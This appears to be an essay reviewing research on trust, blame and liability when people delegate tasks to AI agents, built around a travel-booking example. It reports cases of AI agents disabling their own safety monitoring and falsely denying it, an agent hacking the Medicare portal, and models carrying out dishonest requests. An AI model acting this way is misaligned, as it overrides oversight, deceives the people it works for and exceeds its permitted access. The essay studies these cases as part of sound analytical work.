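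Suppose a pilot enters an altitude limit early in a flight and forgets about it. Twenty minutes later, the aircraft stops climbing. The autopilot is following its instructions, but the pilot wonders why it has levelled off and what it will do next. The pilot is surprised because the system is not doing what they thought it was doing.

The OpenClaw students knew what the agent had done with their email and objected anyway. Pochampally and colleagues therefore treat delegation regret as a separate problem, with a different remedy. A traveller could encounter all of these:

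| Problem | What the agent does | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Buys a ticket for August | Reading the date correctly |
| Automation surprise | Buys two single tickets, and she can't see why | Telling her that two singles cost less than a return |
| Delegation regret | Buys the right ticket while she is still deciding whether to go | Asking her before paying |

Real complaints can fit more than one row. The students who found an unexpected file resemble the surprised pilot more than someone who regrets delegating, because a note saying where the file was might have satisfied them. Researchers could tell these two kinds of complaint apart by explaining the action afterwards. The person probably lacked information if the objection disappears, and probably wanted a say if it remains.

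Pilots may also have less reason to object that an autopilot acted without permission, because their training and procedures largely settle what it may do. Users of AI agents often realize that they didn't want an agent to take an action only after it has done so.

### Something that seems to choose

The damage an unauthorised action does to trust may depend on whether people think the system chose to take it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, Vanneste and Puranam develop a theory of how trust depends on perceived agency, meaning how able people believe a system is to think, plan and act. People usually see more agency in modern AI than in other technologies, but less than in humans.

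INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?* summarises a theory in which perceived agency affects trust in three ways. A system that seems more agentic also seems more capable, which increases trust. People also judge the AI itself more and its designer less, which the article compares to a puppet whose strings are harder to notice when it is more animated. Finally, people expect a betrayal to hurt more if it comes from something that seems able to choose, which makes them less willing to trust it.

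Because these effects work in opposite directions, giving an assistant a name and a voice could raise or lower trust overall. Taking actions could have the same mixed effect if an agent that sends emails seems more agentic than one that drafts them. That would fit the students' view of OpenClaw as both more capable and riskier than a chatbot. But the students may only have meant that sending a bad email does more harm than drafting one.

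### Can an algorithm betray anyone?

Betrayal aversion is a strong dislike of having one's trust violated, beyond any material loss. *A Jagged Little Pill* (Kormylo, 2023) describes an older experiment in which people chose between two air bags. With the first, a driver had a 2% chance of dying in a serious crash. With the second, the chance was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would kill a driver who would otherwise have survived. The second air bag was about half as dangerous, but only 32.6% of people chose it.

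In *Till Tech Do Us Part* (2025), Kormylo, Adjerid and colleagues tested whether people fear betrayal by an algorithm. Kormylo's dissertation describes the experiments in detail. In the main one, 275 online workers played 40 rounds of an investment game for real money. In each round, they could choose how much to invest or leave the decision to an expert. Those who used the expert went straight to the result, so they were delegating rather than taking advice.

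For about half of the participants, the expert was a business student on a video call, and for the rest it was an algorithm. Both used the same formula, which had earned 65% more in a trial run than people did on their own.

After ten rounds, some participants read that the expert would occasionally over-invest on purpose. Others read that it would occasionally make an accidental error, and the rest got no warning. The table shows how often each group used the expert in the remaining 30 rounds:

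| Warning | Human expert | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.1% | 40.6% |
| Accidental errors | 45.2% | 48.9% |
| Deliberate over-investing | 29.1% | 46.2% |

The warning about deliberate over-investing reduced use of the human expert by 16 percentage points, while the warning about errors made no difference. Neither warning reduced use of the algorithm. Participants who had a human expert and read the warning about deliberate over-investing earned about $2.15 less than those who got no warning, roughly a fifth of average earnings, though this estimate is uncertain (p = 0.072).

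A second experiment with 123 students produced a similar pattern. The warning reduced use of the human by 12 points and raised use of the algorithm by 8. Neither change was statistically significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

These results fit Vanneste and Puranam's theory in one respect, because people presumably see more agency in a business student than in a trading formula. Kormylo had expected the warning to reduce use of the algorithm too, since people often apply social rules to computers, but it didn't.

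The air bag result is harder to reconcile with the theory. An air bag can't choose anything, yet people avoided one that might kill them, while an algorithm that over-invested on purpose didn't deter them. Kormylo suggests that products meant to protect people from physical harm may be a special case. Alternatively, participants may have seen the algorithm's occasional over-investment as a design flaw rather than a betrayal.

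The human expert also appeared on video, while the algorithm was an animated graphic. The difference in use could therefore reflect personal contact as well as one expert being human. The algorithm had no name and made no conversation. A language-model agent that has discussed travel plans with a user for months might seem far more agentic, so a test of the theory would have to compare AI systems that differ in how agentic they seem.

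Betrayal also differs from exceeding authorised scope. The experts in the game had permission to invest, and participants had to worry about whose interests the experts would serve. That worry is closer to a concern about benevolence than to one about respect for limits. The traveller may not feel betrayed when her agent emails her colleague, but she may still take away its access to her email.

### Instructions read as permission

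An agent can also exceed its authorised scope by reading too much into an ordinary instruction. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two incidents that OpenAI described in October 2026. In both, an agent doing software work took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One then falsely told its user it hadn't removed the monitoring. OpenAI said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation yet.

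A test of whether the software worked might have missed both problems. The incidents also show that ability and integrity can be hard to separate. Misreading an instruction sounds like a lack of ability, but both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and a false denial would count against a human employee's integrity.

Two incidents at one company show that an instruction can allow actions its author never had in mind, but not how often this happens.

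### What accuracy leaves out

Researchers often judge whether trust is warranted by comparing it with how often a system is right. That works fairly well for an adviser. With an agent, it can make a sensible preference look like a mistake. Suppose a user gives 100 tasks to each of two agents:

| Result | Cautious agent | Eager agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and within authorised scope | 94 | 90 |
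| Correct but beyond authorised scope | 0 | 7 |
| Wrong | 6 | 3 |

The cautious agent did 94 tasks in a way the user accepts, compared with 90 for the eager agent, although the eager agent is right more often (97% of the time, compared with 94%). If she prefers the cautious agent, her trust may be well calibrated to what she wants from it, but a researcher who measured only accuracy would expect her to trust the eager agent more.

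To count actions beyond the authorised scope, researchers need to know what the user would have allowed. They could run the agent on a copy of the task and ask her before each important action. Asking afterwards is less reliable, because a warm reply from the colleague in Lisbon might make her think she would have approved the email. Asking long before also has problems, since people in Yan's experiment often approved actions that their own rules prohibited.

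Even a count of unauthorised actions gives each one equal weight. A user might not mind seven files she didn't ask for, yet might never trust the agent again after it sends one email to the wrong person.

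## Who is held responsible when an agent makes a mistake?

People blame a user less when an AI chose the harmful step than when the user chose it, but they don't shift all of that blame to the company. Some blame the AI itself, which can't pay compensation. When they have to reassign the AI's share of the blame, they often give part of it to the user or the victim.

### Four answers for one ticket

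Suppose the traveller's employer pays for her trip to Lisbon. The software reads 8/6 as 6 August, the employer loses €94, and her manager asks who is responsible. He could mean whose actions led to the loss (causal responsibility), who was careless (moral blame) or who has to pay (legal liability). The traveller may also feel responsible, whatever the answers are.

| | She follows advice | She approves the purchase | She delegates the whole task |
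|---|---|---|---|
| What she did | Bought the August ticket herself | Said yes to a request that showed "6 August" | Asked for a flight on 8/6 |
| Who paid the airline | She did | The agent | The agent |
| Chances to catch the date before payment | Several | One | None |

The ambiguous date she gave helped cause the loss in all three arrangements. Her blame should vary more across them than her part in causing the loss, because people usually consider whether someone could have prevented the harm. On that basis, she is most to blame if she followed the advice and least if she delegated, unless delegating without a check was careless.

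### When the AI does more of the deciding

In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 young adults each read one of three accounts of a legal decision that went wrong. A human reviewer had the final say in all three accounts. Participants then rated responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What the AI did | Responsibility of the reviewer | Responsibility of the AI |
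|---|---|---|
| Searched for documents | 5.56 | 1.99 |
| Recommended a decision | 4.44 | 3.22 |
| Did most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 |

The reviewer's responsibility fell by 1.69 points, or about 1.9 standard deviations, a very large effect. Two thirds of that fall came when the AI started to recommend, so blame can shift before an AI acts. *Intelligence brings responsibility* similarly reports that people hold AI assistants partly responsible even when they only advise a driver. However, Liu and Li's accounts also differed in how much authority the reviewer had and how easily the reviewer could intervene, and the study didn't cover the AI's maker.

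Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, studied an AI that acts. Participants read about a person and an AI whose actions led to the hacking of bank accounts, and rated each one's blame from 0 to 100. Each row below comes from a separate group of 50 to 85 people.

| What happened | Blame of the person | Blame of the AI |
|---|---|---|
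| The person told the AI to hack banks, and it did | 87 | 47 |
| The person asked for money, and the AI decided to hack banks | 50 | 74 |
| The AI set the goal and decided to hack banks | 49 | 73 |
| The AI told the person to hack banks, and the person did | 87 | 57 |

The person gets 37 points less blame in the second row, which is the closest to delegating a whole task, than in the last row, which is the closest to following bad advice. But someone who asks for money hasn't asked for a crime, whereas someone who hacks a bank on an AI's instructions knows what they are doing. The AI did the hacking in both of the first two rows, yet blame differed greatly between them, so who chose the harmful step seems to matter more than who carried it out. If so, people might judge the traveller similarly whether an adviser or an agent picked August, provided she had no reason to notice the mistake.

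In another experiment, the researchers added a developer who had either skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. Their ratings of the user fell, while their ratings of the AI hardly changed. This suggests blame can move from the user to the company, but this developer had clearly done something wrong, and people may be less ready to blame a company whose agent misreads a date.

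*The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that participants assigned less responsibility to a supervisor when the AI was fully autonomous than when it was supervised, and assigned more responsibility to the other parties who might be liable.

### When nobody knows who made the mistake

Unlike in the bank-hacking stories, it is often unclear who chose what when a real mistake happens, and people then tend to blame the human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 1,801 participants in total. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or a human colleague. The team made a harmful error, and the story didn't show whose fault it was. On a 100-point scale, participants held the employee 7 to 14 points more responsible when the teammate was an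 AI (effect sizes from 0.24 to 0.71 standard deviations).

Even when people imagined being the employee, they held themselves more responsible with an AI teammate than with a human one. In one of the studies, they rated their own responsibility at 55.6 with an AI and 45.3 with a human. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to a belief that AI has little autonomy, so the human is the one who could have decided otherwise. A log showing that the agent chose August might therefore protect the traveller from blame, even if she never used it to find the error.

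It is less clear how responsible people feel after a real decision. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes an earlier experiment in which people felt about as responsible and guilty when they shared a decision about money with a machine as with a person. *AI Advisor or Human Expert?* (Stachowicz and Idzikowska) asked 212 people to imagine bad outcomes involving flights, a jacket and shares. Overall, regret didn't depend on whether the advice came from an AI or an expert, although the regret scale was unreliable. Nobody in these studies had handed a whole task to an agent, so the results offer little evidence of how the traveller would feel.

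### Does an AI make a good excuse?

People give up nothing when they rate blame, so some researchers measure how much people will give up to punish someone. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had 633 Americans judge people who had kept 100 points for themselves instead of sharing them with a charity. The judges could use up to 20 of their own points to reduce the selfish person's earnings. They used an average of 5.41 points when the person had received no advice, 4.34 when advice had encouraged selfishness and 6.12 when it had encouraged generosity.

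Bad advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth. Whether the advice came from an AI or a human made no difference to the punishment, even though the judges considered people who had followed an AI more responsible for their choice.

Delegating to a machine may protect people from blame better than delegating to another person. Feier and colleagues had participants solve puzzles and then decide whether their own score or someone else's would determine another player's pay. Some could delegate to an algorithm, and others to a human of similar ability. When the result was bad, those who had delegated to the algorithm were punished less, but when it was good, there was no difference. The two experiments differ too much for a firm comparison, but they suggest that blaming a machine works better for someone who delegated than for someone who took advice.

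### Blame that an AI can't carry

An AI has no legal personality and no money, so a court can't make it pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to the AI's share of the blame. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in two cases each and divide the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. In one case, an AI had deleted a business's data without checking with anyone.

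About 36% of the jurors gave the AI some of the fault in at least one case. One juror gave it 65% for the deleted data and didn't blame the company separately, "since it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". The researchers then told everyone that an AI can't bear legal fault and asked them to divide it again. Here is how one juror did so in a case about a leaked manuscript:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
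|---|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second division | 25% | 30% | 45% | Excluded |

This juror assigned the victim and the user a larger share of the responsibility and the company a smaller one, even though the AI belonged to the company. If the law deducted the victim's share from a $100,000 loss, the victim's compensation would fall from $90,000 to $75,000. When the traveller's own agent loses her money, she is both user and victim, so both increases would count against her.

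When jurors reassigned the AI's share of the blame, the company took on less than the whole of that share in 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI. But a juror who simply scales up the other three shares in proportion also raises the victim's and the user's. In 27% of verdicts, one or both of them received more blame than this scaling would give them.

An agent that seems human might make this worse. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found that people blame an AI more when they see a humanlike mind in it, and warned that AI could become a scapegoat. Among the mock jurors, however, blaming the AI was at most weakly linked to seeing humanlike qualities in the AI systems they used themselves.

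### The nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they barely control. Just as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its maker.

Some of the best evidence for her argument concerns controls that people can't use in time. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the machine has a manual mode, even if the human had no time to switch to it. According to ACSH's *The Illusion of Control*, a summary of the research, manual mode also reduced blame of the manufacturer and the AI. A "stop" button on a booking agent might have the same effect, although its user would have much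 more time to act than the user of a self-driving car.

One argument for holding users responsible is that they chose to delegate. ACSH compares manual mode to a legal principle that applies to drunk drivers, who may not have meant to crash but chose to put themselves in that position. The traveller also chose to give an agent a company card. This argument assumes that she had some control to give up. Mateescu argues that delegation is legitimate only if users can reconstruct what an agent did and why, and can interrupt or refuse it.

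Suppose an employee approves an agent's plan to find the cheapest morning flight and pay for it with the company card. The cheapest fare turns out to be for members of a travel club, so the agent signs her employer up for a €60 membership that renews every year. The plan didn't mention a membership, and she couldn't have foreseen one.

The crumple-zone argument explains why her manager might blame her anyway. Her recorded approval makes her look as if she had more control than she did. The reply also has some merit, because anyone can foresee that an agent with a card might overspend. If she could have set a limit of €100 and didn't, she bears some of the blame for the extra €60, but only for ignoring a general risk. Her approval covered what the plan showed her, and the company that built the agent was in a better position to know that it sometimes joins clubs. She will have less of an excuse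 if the agent does it again next month.

### Asking for a result without asking how

Delegation also changes what people ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one cent per reported point, so reporting a 2 as a 6 earned four extra cents. In the first study, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to do it.

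| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the program exact rules | 75% |
| Chose examples for the program to learn from | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second study with 801 people gave much the same results. To cheat with rules, a participant had to spell out the lie, for example by telling the program to report every 2 as a 6. With the dial, she could ask for profit and let the program misreport the numbers without telling it to.

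The 15% figure may partly reflect confusion about the dial, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest and people who picked a setting at random would have appeared honest 14% of the time. But the main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers, so confusion is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

When people wrote instructions in ordinary language, as they do for today's agents, about a quarter asked for some cheating. They asked machines and humans for about the same amount in the die-roll task, and machines for slightly more in a task about taxes. Machines and humans differed more in whether they obeyed. The language models, which are all now old, carried out most requests for complete dishonesty, while most of the human agents refused. A person's distance from the act may therefore matter less when the assistant is human, because a human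 might object.

Suppose the traveller tells her agent to get the lowest fare "whatever it takes", and it claims a student discount she isn't entitled to. She never asked it to lie. In the experiment by Carro and Lagnado, people who set only a goal got much less blame than those who named the crime. If others judge her the same way, they will blame her less for this vague request than for an explicit instruction to lie, which would also have been harder to give.

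### Wrong advice and wrong purchases in law

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a well-known case about advice, the airline's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket after a death in the family and claim the reduced bereavement fare later. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument. It found that the airline was responsible for the information on its website and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and it ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages.

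The case is less help to a traveller whose own agent buys the wrong ticket. Air Canada's chatbot gave information on the seller's behalf, but her agent acts for her, and the airline sold exactly the ticket her agent ordered. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. In those states the August ticket would probably be binding, and she would have to try to recover her money from the agent's maker, whose terms of service may limit what it owes.

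The law could treat an agent more like an employee or a product. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an employer is usually liable for an employee's whole share of the fault, so a similar rule for AI would keep the agent's share from falling on the user or victim. They also note that the EU applies strict liability to AI products released from 9 December 2026, so a victim doesn't have to prove negligence. But these rules cover harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data, not a purely financial loss like a €94 ticket.

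A separate dispute is whether a user's permission is enough to let an agent use a company's website. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon said that Comet had entered customers' accounts without Amazon's authorisation and was disguised as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

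*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes holding the agent's provider responsible for actions outside the authorised scope and for missing logs. The website would be responsible for negligent security and for turning away properly certified agents, and the user for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings. If she had authorised the agent to buy flights, its misreading of "8/6" doesn't clearly fit any of these categories. The proposal's general principle is that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent or control the risk. Here that is probably the provider, since it could make the agent ask about ambiguous dates.

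### Who answered for the Medicare breach

*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened public and non-public files. Headlines named the agent as the hacker, but the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised the company. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials' anger that OpenAI had taken months to disclose the breach. The delay was OpenAI's own failing, and the company would be responsible for it even if nobody could have foreseen what the agent did.

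The government faced questions too. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra. Public criticism is not a penalty, however, and in October VicNews' *An OpenAI agent hacked Medicare. Will anyone be held responsible?* (2026) still treated the question as open. The incident is also a poor guide to what happens after an agent makes a wrong purchase, because a prime minister can demand an explanation from OpenAI, while the traveller may only be able to submit a customer-service form.

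### Does expected blame discourage delegation?

People have a reason not to use an agent if they expect to take the blame for its mistakes, and a reason to delegate more if they expect to share it. *Blame the Machine?* describes research which found that avoiding blame is a major motive for delegating unpopular decisions to other people. This motive may be weaker with AI. Leib and colleagues cite a study in which experienced managers who wanted to share responsibility preferred a human's advice to an algorithm's, perhaps because they doubted that an algorithm could take any of the blame.

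The experiments with real payments don't show that blame has much effect on how often people delegate. In the puzzle experiment, machines attracted less punishment, but participants apparently didn't anticipate this and were no more likely to delegate to them. They seemed to care more about whether delegating would help the person affected. In the second die-roll study, about half the participants delegated regardless of how they had to instruct the program, even though the dial made it easier to deny intending to cheat. But these participants stood to lose only small sums, and none had a manager to answer to.

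If the traveller's employer promised never to hold staff responsible for an agent's bookings, she might delegate more bookings to the agent without trusting it more.
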